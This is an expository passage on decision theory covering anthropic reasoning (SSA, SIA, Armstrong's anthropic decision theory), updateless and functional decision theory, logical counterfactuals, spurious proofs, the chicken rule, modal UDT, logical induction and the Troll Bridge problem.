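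| | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All deciders say "yea" | $100 | $1,000 |
| All deciders say "nay" | $700 | $700 |

If the deciders disagree, it receives nothing.

If the ten could agree on a plan beforehand, they would choose "nay", which is worth $700, while "yea" is worth $550 on average. But someone who learns that she is a decider should be 90% confident of tails. If she assumes that any other deciders will answer as she does, "yea" now seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

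It's hard to find fault with the 90%, because all ten people existed before the toss and becoming a decider is ordinary evidence. The mistake is in how she combines it with the payoffs. On tails, nine people each take credit for the whole donation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested to Yudkowsky that each copy should count only her share of the responsibility. Saying "yea" gains $300 on tails, which nine deciders share, and costs $600 on heads, for which one decider is responsible. Its value to each decider is then

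0.9 × 300/9 − 0.1 × 600 = −$30

There are five deciders on average, so the total is 5 × −$30 = −$150, which is the difference between the two plans. The same correction works for the coloured rooms. Each copy in a green room values agreeing at −$2, and there are ten such copies on average, so the total is again −$20. Yudkowsky's first reaction to the suggestion was distaste, but it gives the same answer as UDT in both cases.

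A CDT agent doesn't take credit for the other deciders' answers, but she can still get stuck on the answer she expects from them. If she expects "nay", she says "nay" too. If she expects "yea", then saying "yea" is worth $910 to her and "nay" only $70, because on tails her dissent would cancel the donation. Either answer is therefore stable when the deciders expect it from each other, as in the game with two buttons.

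A LessWrong post of July 6, 2026 treats counterfactual mugging as a limiting case of Psy-Kosh's problem. To see how, suppose that a fraction f of the group become deciders on tails and a fraction 1 − f on heads. A decider who updates and takes full credit prefers "yea" to "nay" by

300f − 600(1 − f)

This is positive whenever f is above 2/3, although from the prior "yea" is worse by $150 whatever f is. As f approaches 1, deciders become certain that the coin landed tails. At the limit, there are no deciders if the coin lands heads, so the donation in that case can depend on what a decider would say only if someone predicts it. A person who says "nay" then gives up $300 in the world she knows she is in for the sake of $600 in a world she knows she isn't in, which is the same kind of trade an agent makes by paying Omega.

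Psy-Kosh's ten people all want to help one charity, and the July post gives its ten copies a shared bank account. Without a shared interest like these, the argument needs a further assumption. According to the post, a simulated person needn't care about the real one, but a rational agent would change herself so that identical versions of her care about each other.

### Two ways of counting observers

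Philosophers use two main rules to update on one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), an observer gives each possible world its ordinary probability, then reasons as if someone had picked her at random from the observers who actually exist in that world. She counts only the observers she might have been, who make up her "reference class." Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), she reasons as if someone had picked her at random from all the observers who might exist, so worlds with more observers become more probable. Halfers about Sleeping Beauty follow SSA and thirders follow SIA.

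Bostrom used the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment to attack SIA. Physicists have two remaining candidates for a final theory, T1 and T2, which their evidence supports equally. The universe contains a trillion times as many observers if T2 is true as it does if T1 is true. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because T2 is a trillion times more likely given that we exist.

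Dai then supposes that the experiment costs $1. If people skip it and assume T2, but T1 is true, a power plant built on the wrong theory will explode and kill someone. A UDT agent doesn't update on her existence, so she keeps the probability of each theory at one half. But about a trillion times as many instances of her algorithm run in the T2 worlds, and each saves a dollar by skipping the experiment. If she simply adds up the gains and losses, she skips it unless a death is worse than losing about a trillion dollars.

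She therefore acts like the presumptuous philosopher without sharing his confidence in T2. Anyone who finds this appalling has to dispute her values rather than her view of the evidence, by explaining why a trillion small savings don't outweigh one death, or why each person should count for less in a crowded universe. Dai compares this to Yudkowsky's puzzle of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye.

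Readers had doubts about this translation. One warned that linking the two subjects lets a bad intuition about one cause mistakes about the other. Another complained that UDT leaves all the original questions to be settled by an unspecified "preference". A third said he cared only about whichever world was real, and would therefore pay for the experiment. Dai replied that if this reader expected to meet Omega, he would want his future self to care about other worlds too.

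### A price for each kind of caring

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, worked out in detail which preferences lead to which bets. He describes his anthropic decision theory as the anthropic version of UDT. It uses the ordinary probabilities of worlds and assigns no probability to the agent being one observer or another.

His test case is the ticket on tails that Beauty could buy at every awakening, now a coupon that costs x pounds and pays £1. To separate the kinds of selfishness, he also considers a version with two identical women, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads, a machine creates just one of them, with equal chances for each, and on tails it creates both. For Sleeping Beauty, a policy of buying is worth:

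| What she values | Expected value of buying | Highest price | Bets like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's total welfare | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x | £2/3 | SIA |
| The average welfare of the copies | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x | £1/2 | SSA |
| Herself, as this physical person | ½ × (1 − x) − ¼ × x | £2/3 | SIA |
| Herself, as whoever has her psychology | ½ × (1 − x) − ½ × x | £1/2 | SSA |

The last two rows differ when the coin lands heads and only Snow White exists. A psychologically selfish Beauty minds if Snow White loses money in that case, because Snow White has the same psychology and is the only one who exists, while a physically selfish Beauty doesn't mind. On tails, when both exist, neither kind of Beauty cares about Snow White.

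Armstrong derives these prices from three assumptions. The first is that an agent can commit herself to a later decision, unless her later self has forgotten the commitment or wants something different. This assumption is enough when Beauty can plan on Sunday. In the incubator problem, a machine creates the copies from nothing, so there is no one to plan beforehand. Armstrong therefore also assumes that an agent's choice shouldn't depend on how she came to face it. The copies then act as an earlier Beauty would have wanted.

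Selfish copies need the third assumption as well, because each wants the money for herself and an earlier Beauty couldn't commit them to a choice. The assumption requires agents to choose alike in any two problems that offer the same possible combinations of decisions with the same utilities. Combinations in which identical copies choose differently don't count as possible. A causal theorist can object that this implicitly relies on evidential reasoning, and Armstrong acknowledges the concern. He suggests treating the assumption as a deal that every selfish agent would like the others to accept.

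The correspondence even reproduces one of SSA's known defects, which is that its verdicts depend on the choice of reference class. Suppose an agent cares about average welfare among the copies and n other people. Her highest price is then

(2 + 2n) / (4 + 3n)

This is 1/2 when n is zero, 0.647 when n is 10, and close to 2/3 when n is very large. Enlarging the reference class moves SSA's probabilities towards SIA's in the same way. So the arbitrary choice of whom to count as a possible self becomes a choice of whom to care about, which is a familiar kind of question.

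For agents who aren't identical, Armstrong looks for "self-confirming linkings". A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true because they believe it. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma both believe they will choose alike, they both cooperate, so the belief is correct. If they both believe they will choose differently, they both defect, so the belief is false. Agents who follow the theory adopt self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same. Armstrong doesn't say how they should choose when several linkings are available and each agent prefers a different one.

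### The philosopher and the end of the world

Armstrong applies the theory to a presumptuous philosopher who has a trillion trillion counterparts in the larger universe and none in the smaller. If the philosopher values total welfare, he accepts odds of a trillion trillion to one that he is in the larger universe, because all his counterparts make the same bet and their winnings add up. If he is selfish, he accepts only even odds, because he gets a single prize however many others win. Armstrong thinks neither bet is paradoxical once we know what the philosopher wants. According to Armstrong's table, though, only a psychologically selfish philosopher would insist on even odds, and a physically selfish one would bet as if he valued total welfare.

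The doomsday argument uses the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to reason about when humanity will go extinct. It treats each of us as someone picked at random from all humans who ever live. If humanity lasts a long time, the people alive now are among its earliest members, which would be very unlikely for a random pick. Our position would be unremarkable if humanity died out soon, so the argument concludes that early extinction is much more likely than we would estimate from the physical risks alone.

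In Armstrong's version, an event X has probability p and would ensure humanity's survival, so that Ω people live in total. Otherwise only ω people do. An unrelated event Y also has probability p. The agent can have a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. An agent who values average welfare finds the first worth p/Ω and the second worth

p × [p/Ω + (1 − p)/ω]

The second is always worth more. If p is one half and survival means ten times as many people, the second is worth 5.5 times as much.

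This agent thinks that X and Y are equally likely, though an observer might infer from her choice that she expects doom. She prefers the coupon on Y because it can pay out in a small population, where a pound raises the average more. An agent who values total welfare is indifferent between the coupons. Armstrong concludes that the argument gives no reason to fear extinction more than the objective risks warrant.

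### Is there still something to believe?

These results show that preferences can account for the bets, but not whether the probabilities still refer to anything. Armstrong thinks the usual reasons for having probabilities fail here. Long-run frequencies don't help, because Beauty's success rate depends on whether we count awakenings or experiments. Dutch book arguments, which show that someone with incoherent probabilities will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, don't help either, because they depend on an assumption about how much the copies value each other.

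A critic on LessWrong replied that this confuses beliefs with values. Suppose Monday's Beauty thinks there is an even chance that a Tuesday copy will exist. If she values that copy as much as herself, she will give up one piece of chocolate to guarantee the copy two pieces if it exists. If she is selfish, she won't give up any, even though her belief about whether the copy will exist hasn't changed. Betting rates depend on both beliefs and values, so the fact that hers vary with her values doesn't show that she has no beliefs. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) similarly argues that SIA and some forms of SSA have support as rules of belief, independent of how well they combine with a decision theory.

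Another objection on LessWrong is that caring about average gains can stop an agent from learning from ordinary evidence. An experimenter tosses a coin, tells 99 people the true result and tells one person the opposite. Someone who hears "heads" would normally pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If she cares about the average gain among people who heard what she heard, she pays at most 50 cents, because buying at price x gains them 1 − x on average if the coin landed heads and loses them x if it landed tails. In a universe large enough for someone to hear every possible message whatever the truth is, she would never learn anything. An agent who adds up the gains instead of averaging them does pay 99 cents. This looks like a good reason to reject averaging, but it is an argument about learning, and Dai regards the choice between adding and averaging as ethical.

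Experience might also favour one rule over the other. *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities* (2018) describes a UDT agent who values her future copies half by the SSA weighting and half by the SIA weighting. Suppose a coin is tossed each round, and she is split in two if it lands tails. If every copy counts equally, as under SIA, about two thirds of the tosses that a typical copy remembers are tails. If each split divides the weight between the two copies, as under SSA, about half are. A copy who remembers 20 tails in 30 tosses has a record about 5.5 times as probable under the SIA weighting as under the SSA weighting. Her next decision therefore mostly affects copies that matter under the SIA weighting, and she acts as if she had found evidence for SIA.

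The post argues that this undermines the popular view that there is no unique answer. But the agent behaves this way only because she started with a mixture of the two weightings. An agent who started with only one of them would never change her weighting, and UDT doesn't specify which to start with.

### Favouring this copy

Most people care more about themselves than about others, and many would also care more about themselves than about an exact duplicate. Values that depend on which person, place or time is one's own are called indexical. Dai's utility function has no "me" in it, so it can't express such values, as the selfish argument for taking Right in Bomb showed.

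Indexical values also conflict with themselves when copying is possible. In the discussion of *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai describes an egoist who is about to be copied. One copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes this copy will give the other 2 units, since she expects to continue as either copy. But the copy will also be an egoist and will take the 1 unit for itself. She therefore has a reason to change her values before she is copied, which is what Dai means by saying such values are not reflectively consistent.

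Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent. Its utility could depend on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning machine. Or it could start out caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. Both kinds of agent refuse to pay Omega, and both would want to modify themselves. Third, the agent could have fixed values that include a detailed description of one particular individual. This design is stable but doesn't fit humans, who aren't born with descriptions of themselves in their brains.

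A reader suggested that a brain needs no description of the person it cares about, because it can point to the person it is in, as an address stored on a computer refers to a place on that computer. Human selfishness may well work this way. But once someone copies that person, the two brains' pointers refer to different people, and the egoist's conflict returns.

A person who decided to repair her selfish values could freeze them as they are now, so that she permanently favours the individual she happens to be. She could also regard each narrowing of her concern as a mistake and undo it. If she undid every narrowing since before her first observation, she wouldn't be selfish at all. Dai didn't know which option was right, or whether she should leave her values as they were.

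This uncertainty affects the argument for paying Omega. An agent who updates on tails behaves exactly like one who stops caring about the heads world when she sees tails. In a discussion of *sudt a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* (2014), Dai suggested that it is hard to insist that UDT handles counterfactual mugging correctly until we know whether selfishness is a mistake. The post had argued for paying, and its author agreed that the argument needed an answer to this reinterpretation of updating as a change in what the agent cares about.

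By 2023 Dai had become more doubtful about this approach. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists indexical values as an open problem and says that UDT "solves" this problem only by assuming that agents have none. Treating the rules of anthropic reasoning as preferences also seemed to him to sidestep the question, unless someone can explain where the preferences come from and whether some of them are right. He knew of no good argument that the approach was wrong, but he suspected that it might have made the problem harder, because people rarely solve ethical problems.

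Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory of agents called infra-Bayesian physicalism, was less worried. She replied that precommitting to caring about your copies is always sensible, so people who don't care about theirs are being irrational. She compared them to people whose preferences reverse as a reward gets closer. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree about what to value, and rational versions should be able to negotiate an agreement.

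This argument is persuasive for the egoist before the copying. If she gives herself an even chance of being either copy, committing to the generous choice raises her expected pleasure from half a unit to 1 unit. But afterwards, the copy who chooses gains nothing by being generous. If she didn't commit beforehand, she is in the same position as Nesov's agent after tails. Copies created by an incubator never had an earlier self who could commit them, so the argument needs something like Armstrong's second assumption to apply to them.

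The commitment also leaves part of her values open, because it only requires her to treat her copies alike once they exist. If a coin toss decides whether there will be one copy tomorrow or two, she still has to decide whether two happy copies are better than one. Her answer determines whether she should pay two thirds of a pound for Armstrong's coupon or only half a pound.

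## Supposing that a fixed program returns something else

To decide what to pay for Armstrong's coupon, an agent compares what happens if her algorithm S buys it with what happens if S doesn't. Only one of these can happen, because S is a fixed program and its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, just as 34 + 42 = 76 is. If S buys the coupon, then "S refuses the coupon" is false in the same way as "34 + 42 = 77", but to apply UDT she must still suppose that S refuses. A supposition that a computation returns something other than what it actually returns is called a logical counterfactual.

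Ordinary logic doesn't help much, because it counts "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. Suppose S takes one box in Newcomb's problem. Then "if S takes two boxes, the agent gets $1,000" is true, but so is "if S takes two boxes, Santa Claus appears." UDT has to use the first sentence and ignore the second, so it needs some way to tell them apart.

In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider a way around this problem. The agent could ask, without contradiction, what would happen if she used a different decision function that does take two boxes. But Newcomb's predictor studied her actual function, so this change affects only her choice. To make the prediction match her choice, she must suppose that the predictor would have forecast a different output from her actual function, which raises the original problem again.

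They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians discuss what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison helps only partly, because those mathematicians don't know which of the two is impossible, whereas an agent who can read her own code might find out what she is going to do before she has finished comparing her options.

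### Searching for proofs

Dai left these suppositions to a "mathematical intuition" that he did not specify. Slepnev and Nesov replaced it with a search for proofs. LessWrong's page on Nesov's version, "ambient decision theory", emphasises that an agent can control which mathematical structure a fixed definition defines. For example, "the number that this world program returns" is a fixed definition, and S's output determines whether that number is 1,000,000 or 1,000.

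Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, writes Newcomb's problem as a world program that calls S once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. S has the source code of the world program and of itself. It works in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, which can also express statements about programs. For each action a, S looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

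S returns a ⇒ the world program returns u

Once the program has a payoff u for every action, it returns the action with the highest payoff. In Newcomb's problem, the sentences that assign $1,000,000 to taking one box and $1,000 to taking two are easy to prove. The proof substitutes the same answer for both calls to S and calculates the payoff, without examining how S works.

S doesn't need a list of its instances either. If the predictor runs different code, and Peano arithmetic proves that this code always returns what S returns, the same two sentences still have proofs. This partly answers the critic who asked when two computations should appear as the same piece of code in a world program, because S can find the connection by itself where a proof of equivalence exists.

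### The five-and-ten problem

The trouble starts when S can prove too much about itself. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10, and the world program pays her whichever sum she takes. She searches for proofs in an order that she knows, and she would find any proof that taking $10 brings nothing before she found a proof that it brings some other sum. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, works out what can happen:

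1. Assume there is a proof that she takes $5.
2. Then there is also a proof that she doesn't take $10.
3. A refutation of P is enough to prove "if P, then Q", so there is a proof that if she takes $10, she gets nothing.
4. She finds that proof before the honest one. She also finds a proof that taking $5 brings $5.
5. She compares $5 with nothing and takes $5.

So if there is a proof that she takes $5, she takes $5. Peano arithmetic can prove this from her source code. By Löb's theorem, if it proves "if X has a proof, then X is true", it also proves X, so it proves that she takes $5. It can therefore prove this kind of implication only for sentences that it proves anyway. For example, a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has a proof" has a proof by Löb's theorem, and so it is true.

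Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent takes $5, and she does. The logic is sound, and "If she takes $10, she gets nothing" is true because she never takes $10. But she turns down the $10 because of what is called a spurious proof, one that exists only because she turns it down.

The argument works only if she knows a good deal about her own search. It can't work for every search order, because the same steps would then also prove that she takes $10, and Peano arithmetic would be inconsistent.

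An agent can also be misled by a spurious proof without searching for proofs itself. Benja Fallenstein first noticed that spurious proofs threaten UDT, and *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) constructs a case. Its agent receives a proof from a separate program and takes action a if the proof is valid and shows that a is best. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The separate program searches for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. If such a proof exists, the program finds it, the agent takes action 1, and the claim becomes true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. So whoever selects the proofs can lead an agent to a worse action, even if the agent acts only on valid ones.

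It could also happen by accident. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out the 10. The proof that the agent would get 10 has to follow that calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it, because it only has to show that the agent never reaches it. An agent who starts with the actions likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first. If the long calculation ended in a payment of 0, she might choose correctly, but still because of a spurious proof.

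### Playing chicken with one's own proofs

An earlier version of the algorithm considered only proofs up to a certain length, but nothing in the world program determines what the limit should be. One of Slepnev's readers suggested instead rejecting any conditional whose shortest proof works by refuting its first half. Slepnev answered that a small malicious change to the formal system can make some proofs longer than others. Whether the agent took one box would then depend on accidental details of how she lists her proofs.

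Nesov's remedy is the "chicken rule". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that she won't take some action. If she finds one, she takes that action immediately. Doing so would make the proof's conclusion false, so if the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, no such proof exists.

Slepnev's model combines this rule with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. S uses the oracle to check whether a sentence has a proof, so it needs no limit on proof length. Suppose Peano arithmetic proved that one-boxing brings $1,000,000 and also that it brings $42. It would then prove that S doesn't one-box, since the world program can't return both. But the chicken rule would then make S one-box, so Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if Peano arithmetic is sound, S finds no spurious payoffs.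 More generally, S returns whichever action Peano arithmetic proves to be best, if there is one.

An action may have no provable payoff, in which case Slepnev's instructions are to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair." The model handles a prisoner's dilemma between identical programs with identical payoffs. Slepnev thought extending it to different programs would be moderately difficult, and wrote that there was no known way to begin extending it to different payoffs.

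Within its own setting, however, the chicken rule is hard to avoid. Benson-Tilsen studies agents with a provability oracle who check possible payoffs for each action in a known order and keep the first one that has a proof. Such an agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and on which payoff she checks first for each action. If she checks 5 first for the $5 and 0 first for the $10, she takes $5. To be sure of the best result in every problem of this kind, she has to start, for every action, with a payoff at least as good as any she could get. This has the same effect as the chicken rule, because a spurious proof of that payoff would lead her to take the action, and the system would then have proved something false.

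Benson-Tilsen doesn't much like this conclusion. The agent is deliberately sabotaging her knowledge of herself, and it isn't clear that she would keep the rule if she could edit her own code. Nesov also lost some of his enthusiasm. The rule roughly replaces the agent in the world with an equivalent one that can't be understood within the formal system, but anyone who could find all the agent's instances and replace them would already have solved the problem.

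### Modal UDT

A later version needs neither the oracle nor the explicit rule. It uses provability logic, a formal language with a symbol for "it is provable that". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used this logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to design programs that read each other's source code before they play. These programs can cooperate with opponents whose code isn't identical to theirs, and they never cooperate with one that defects. The oracle is unnecessary because a computer can work out which sentences about these programs are true.

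Modal UDT starts with the best outcome and checks, for each action in turn, whether there is a proof that the action leads to it. It takes the first action that has such a proof. If no action has one, it moves to the second-best outcome, and so on down the list. If nothing is provable for any outcome, it takes a default action.

In the five-and-ten problem, the agent first asks whether taking $5 provably brings $10. A proof of this would also show that she doesn't take $5. But she would take $5 if she found such a proof, so a sound system contains none. She then finds a proof that taking $10 brings $10, and takes it. Checking the best outcome first serves the same purpose here as the chicken rule, as one would expect from Benson-Tilsen's theorem.

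The main positive result concerns "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what an agent does, not on how she decided to do it. If provability logic can show that a problem is fair, adding certain true axioms to Peano arithmetic lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get. The original proof added an axiom that just lists what each action leads to, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports a better version by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff that needs only a sufficiently strong axiom about consistency.

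We still have to choose the axiom to suit the problem. No single theory does best in every fair problem, because for any theory we can build a world that computes what the theory would do there, gives second prize to anyone who does the same, and first prize to anyone who does something else. This isn't much of a criticism of the theory, since it would have won second prize whatever it returned.

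Predictors cause more serious trouble if they prove what the agent will do instead of running her. Suppose that in one world she wins if Peano arithmetic proves that she goes left, and in another she wins if it proves that she goes right. Always going left wins in the first world and always going right wins in the second, but no modal agent wins in both.

If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove that a modal agent goes left in one world and right in the other. The agent's choices depend only on what is provable. If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable in either world, and the agent would do the same thing in both. A proof that the agent's choices differ would therefore prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

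Giving the agent a stronger proof system doesn't remove the difficulty. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* considers an agent who uses a stronger system for each successive proof search. When the predictor also relies on proofs, the agent can still do worse than one who always takes the same action.

### Probabilities for unproved statements

Dai would rather use conditional probabilities than search for proofs. In Benson-Tilsen's description of this version, the agent scores a policy π by conditioning her beliefs on the statement "my algorithm always follows policy π". She therefore needs probabilities for mathematical statements that she has neither proved nor refuted, including statements about herself. Standard probability theory can't represent this uncertainty, because it gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1 from the start.

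Logical induction supplies such probabilities by treating them as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Roughly, logical induction requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits. If prices kept failing to reflect a simple pattern, a trader could make such profits by betting on it, so prices come to reflect these patterns before anyone has proofs. For a distant, uncomputed digit of π, a share in each of the ten possible values should cost about 10 cents.

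This doesn't settle what would happen if the agent did something she never does. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. A trader could start with most of the money in the market, bet accurately on what happens if the agent takes $5, and bet that she would get less than $5 if she took $10. She believes the prices and takes $5. The second bet applies only if she takes $10, so it is void and he gets his money back. He can repeat this every round without losing money on the false bet.

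This is a worst case, and the problem is milder when proofs are available. A commenter points out that prices that respect simple logic and give probability 1 to whatever has already been proved would handle the five-and-ten problem correctly. The worry is about decisions where the agent can't prove what her actions lead to and has to generalise from experience, because she has no experience of actions she never takes.

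She could get some by exploring, which means occasionally acting at random. This works in the five-and-ten problem, where she ends up taking the $10 nearly every time. But a random action may have different consequences from the same action taken deliberately, especially if someone is predicting her.

Suppose she also receives $100 times the probability that a predictor assigns to her taking $5. The predictor has the same beliefs as she does and can't foresee when she will explore. An agent who always took $5 would get about $105 each time. But in the rounds where she explores, the prediction is the same whichever sum she takes, so $10 always looks better by $5. She learns to take $10 nearly every time and loses almost all the bonus. She learns to defect against an opponent who is trying to imitate her for the same reason.

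### Troll Bridge

Sam Eisenstat found a case that is harder to blame on inexperience. *Troll Bridge* presents it as a story about an agent who wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 to her, and staying off the bridge is worth 0. If she crosses for a bad reason, a troll blows up the bridge and her payoff is −10.

For an agent who relies on proofs, the bad reason is an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic. She can't prove that the system is consistent, so she can't prove that the bridge is safe, and she understandably stays off it. Oddly, she can also prove that the bridge would explode if she crossed, so she seems to think that crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

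An agent who uses probabilities should be able to weigh the risk. Suppose she gives probability zero to anything she can refute and chooses by conditional expected utility. Conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined, so she also has a version of the chicken rule, which tells her to cross if her probability of crossing is zero. The troll destroys the bridge if she crosses because of that rule. She can now reason as follows:

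1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing brings −10. Her expected utility for crossing is then −10, which is worse than 0.
2. So if she crosses anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does bring −10.

If there is a proof that crossing brings −10, then crossing brings −10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, so the agent does not cross the bridge.

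Her refusal doesn't depend on the size of the risk. If she lost only 0.000001 in an explosion and had a 1% chance of crossing for the bad reason, she would still refuse, even though crossing would be worth about 9.9 on any ordinary calculation. Exploring doesn't help, because crossing at random is also a bad reason, and the troll can punish that too. An agent who uses logical induction may cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing.

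Some people don't see a paradox here. One commenter on the version with proofs argued that an agent who crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent, so it had better not cross. The reply was that nobody should choose a chess move this way. A player considering what would follow from a move shouldn't start by assuming that she must be mad to make it. Otherwise she might reject a good move only because it looks mad, when her rejecting it is the only reason it looks that way.

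The reply seems right to me about what we want from a counterfactual, but it doesn't provide one. *Troll Bridge* compares the case to the smoking lesion, in which an EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a symptom of something wrong with her. Crossing the bridge is likewise a symptom of faulty reasoning. In both cases the agent treats her own action as evidence, which is what conditioning on it means. This is a problem for Dai's preferred approach. The chicken rule was meant to block spurious proofs, but here it allows another argument of the same kind.

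Relying on short proofs to identify the genuine counterfactuals doesn't avoid the problem. Eisenstat's example, which was originally abstract mathematics without a troll, was meant as a counterexample to that idea. *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* gives a simplified version, in which the agent gets 5 for playing safe and otherwise 10 or 0, depending on whether Peano arithmetic is consistent.

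*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) mentions that an "easy" way to pass the test is to replace conditioning with some notion of causal or logical counterfactual, as FDT does.

### Cutting a graph at the decision function

FDT borrows its method from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. Pearl represents a situation as a graph, with arrows from causes to effects. To find out what would happen if a variable had a certain value, you set it to that value, ignore the arrows that lead into it, and recalculate everything downstream. He writes this operation as "do". If V is the agent's utility and x is what she has observed, a CDT agent picks the act a that maximises

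E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

An FDT agent's graph also includes variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One of them stands for the output of her own decision procedure, given her probabilities P, her graph G and her observation x. She maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, arrows run from the program's output to both the agent's act and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it 1% likely. One-boxing therefore has an expected value of $990,000, and two-boxing $11,000. A CDT agent sets only the act, which has no arrow to the prediction.

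The method still works when an agent can predict her own choice. Suppose an FDT agent is almost certain that she will one-box, and therefore that the box is full. To evaluate two-boxing, she sets her function's output to "two boxes", recalculates, and finds that the box would probably be empty. An EDT agent who is certain that she will two-box can't evaluate one-boxing, because she can't condition on something with probability zero. She two-boxes only because she was certain that she would. In the five-and-ten problem, an FDT agent with the obvious graph sets her output to $10 and gets $10, however sure she was that she would take $5.

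She can also cross the troll's bridge if her graph has no arrow from her decision to the consistency of arithmetic. Leaving that arrow out seems sensible, but the theory has no rules for drawing the graph, so whoever draws it makes the important judgement.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any mathematical sentence and describes how things would be if it were true. It could tell us, for example, how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They don't know how to define such an operator, so they require the agent to have the graph already. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for logical arrows. Experiments would be hard to use here, because we can't make 6288 + 1048 equal a different number. They call this problem "perhaps the largest open problem" in the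 study of FDT, and aren't sure that Pearl's kind of graph can represent logical dependence at all.

So a UDT agent can either condition, and risk treating her choice as a symptom, or use a graph that somebody else has to supply. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a footnote that some functional decision theorists still hope for a way to condition on false mathematical statements, which would remove the need for a graph. They had no definition of the probabilities this requires.

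Recent work hasn't closed the gap. The 2025 paper by Demski and colleagues on when agents would keep their own design deliberately avoids treating time or causality explicitly. If a change that an agent makes to herself can affect only her future, that restriction has to be written into the particular decision problem. LessWrong's article on UDT still lists logical uncertainty as not yet properly formalised. This slightly understates what logical induction achieved, but it is a fair description of what an agent needs in order to consider an output that she will never return.

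## Finding a computation in a physical world

Even if an agent could work out what would follow from a different output, she would still need to know where in the world her program, S, runs. Dai's algorithm makes this easy because each world is written as a program, so she only has to look for the lines that call S.

A physicist's description of Newcomb's problem gives the values of some fields and the laws by which they change. It includes the agent's brain, the predictor's computer and the million dollars, but nothing in it marks the brain and the computer as running the same algorithm, or the money as something the agent wants. Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* assumes that someone has already translated her preferences about the physical universe into preferences about a program. He named faithful translation as the second major open problem for his theory, after uncertainty about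 mathematics. Solving it requires finding the agent's instances in the physics and specifying what she values there.

### A program in a rock

If any mapping from physical states to the steps of a program counts, almost any physical process runs almost any program. Suppose a run of S takes a thousand steps. A rock warming in the sun passes through at least a thousand different states, so we can pair its first state with the first step of S, its second with the second, and so on. Under this mapping the rock runs S, and under another it runs a chess program. MacAskill's worry about the US economy is one case of this problem.

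One reply is that the pairing covers only what S actually does. If S had returned something else, the rock would have warmed in the same way, while a computer running S would have behaved differently. This seems right, but it requires supposing that a fixed program returns something else, and nobody knows how to define that in general.

The difficulty also affects agents that learn. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) considers agents like AIXI, which know the world only as a stream of observations and actions. To use a theory of physics, such an agent needs "bridge rules" that specify which physical events are its observations and which are its actions. A rule that connects the agent to a robot's camera and motors is about as long as one that connects it to a clump of dust in outer space. If the agent prefers short hypotheses, it starts out finding the two rules about equally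 plausible and needs a lot of data to rule out the dust.

She is also unsure whether throwing a towel over her camera would break the laws of physics, because "everything changes once all the pixels go black" is a short addition to a theory about pixels. In a theory about fields, the same addition would be long and contrived, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in physics.

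### Beliefs about physics and programs together

Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian physicalism is the most developed attempt to do without bridge rules. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of the set, a condition called Knightian uncertainty. The agent scores a policy under each hypothesis by the worst result that any member allows, then averages these scores using ordinary prior weights on the hypotheses.

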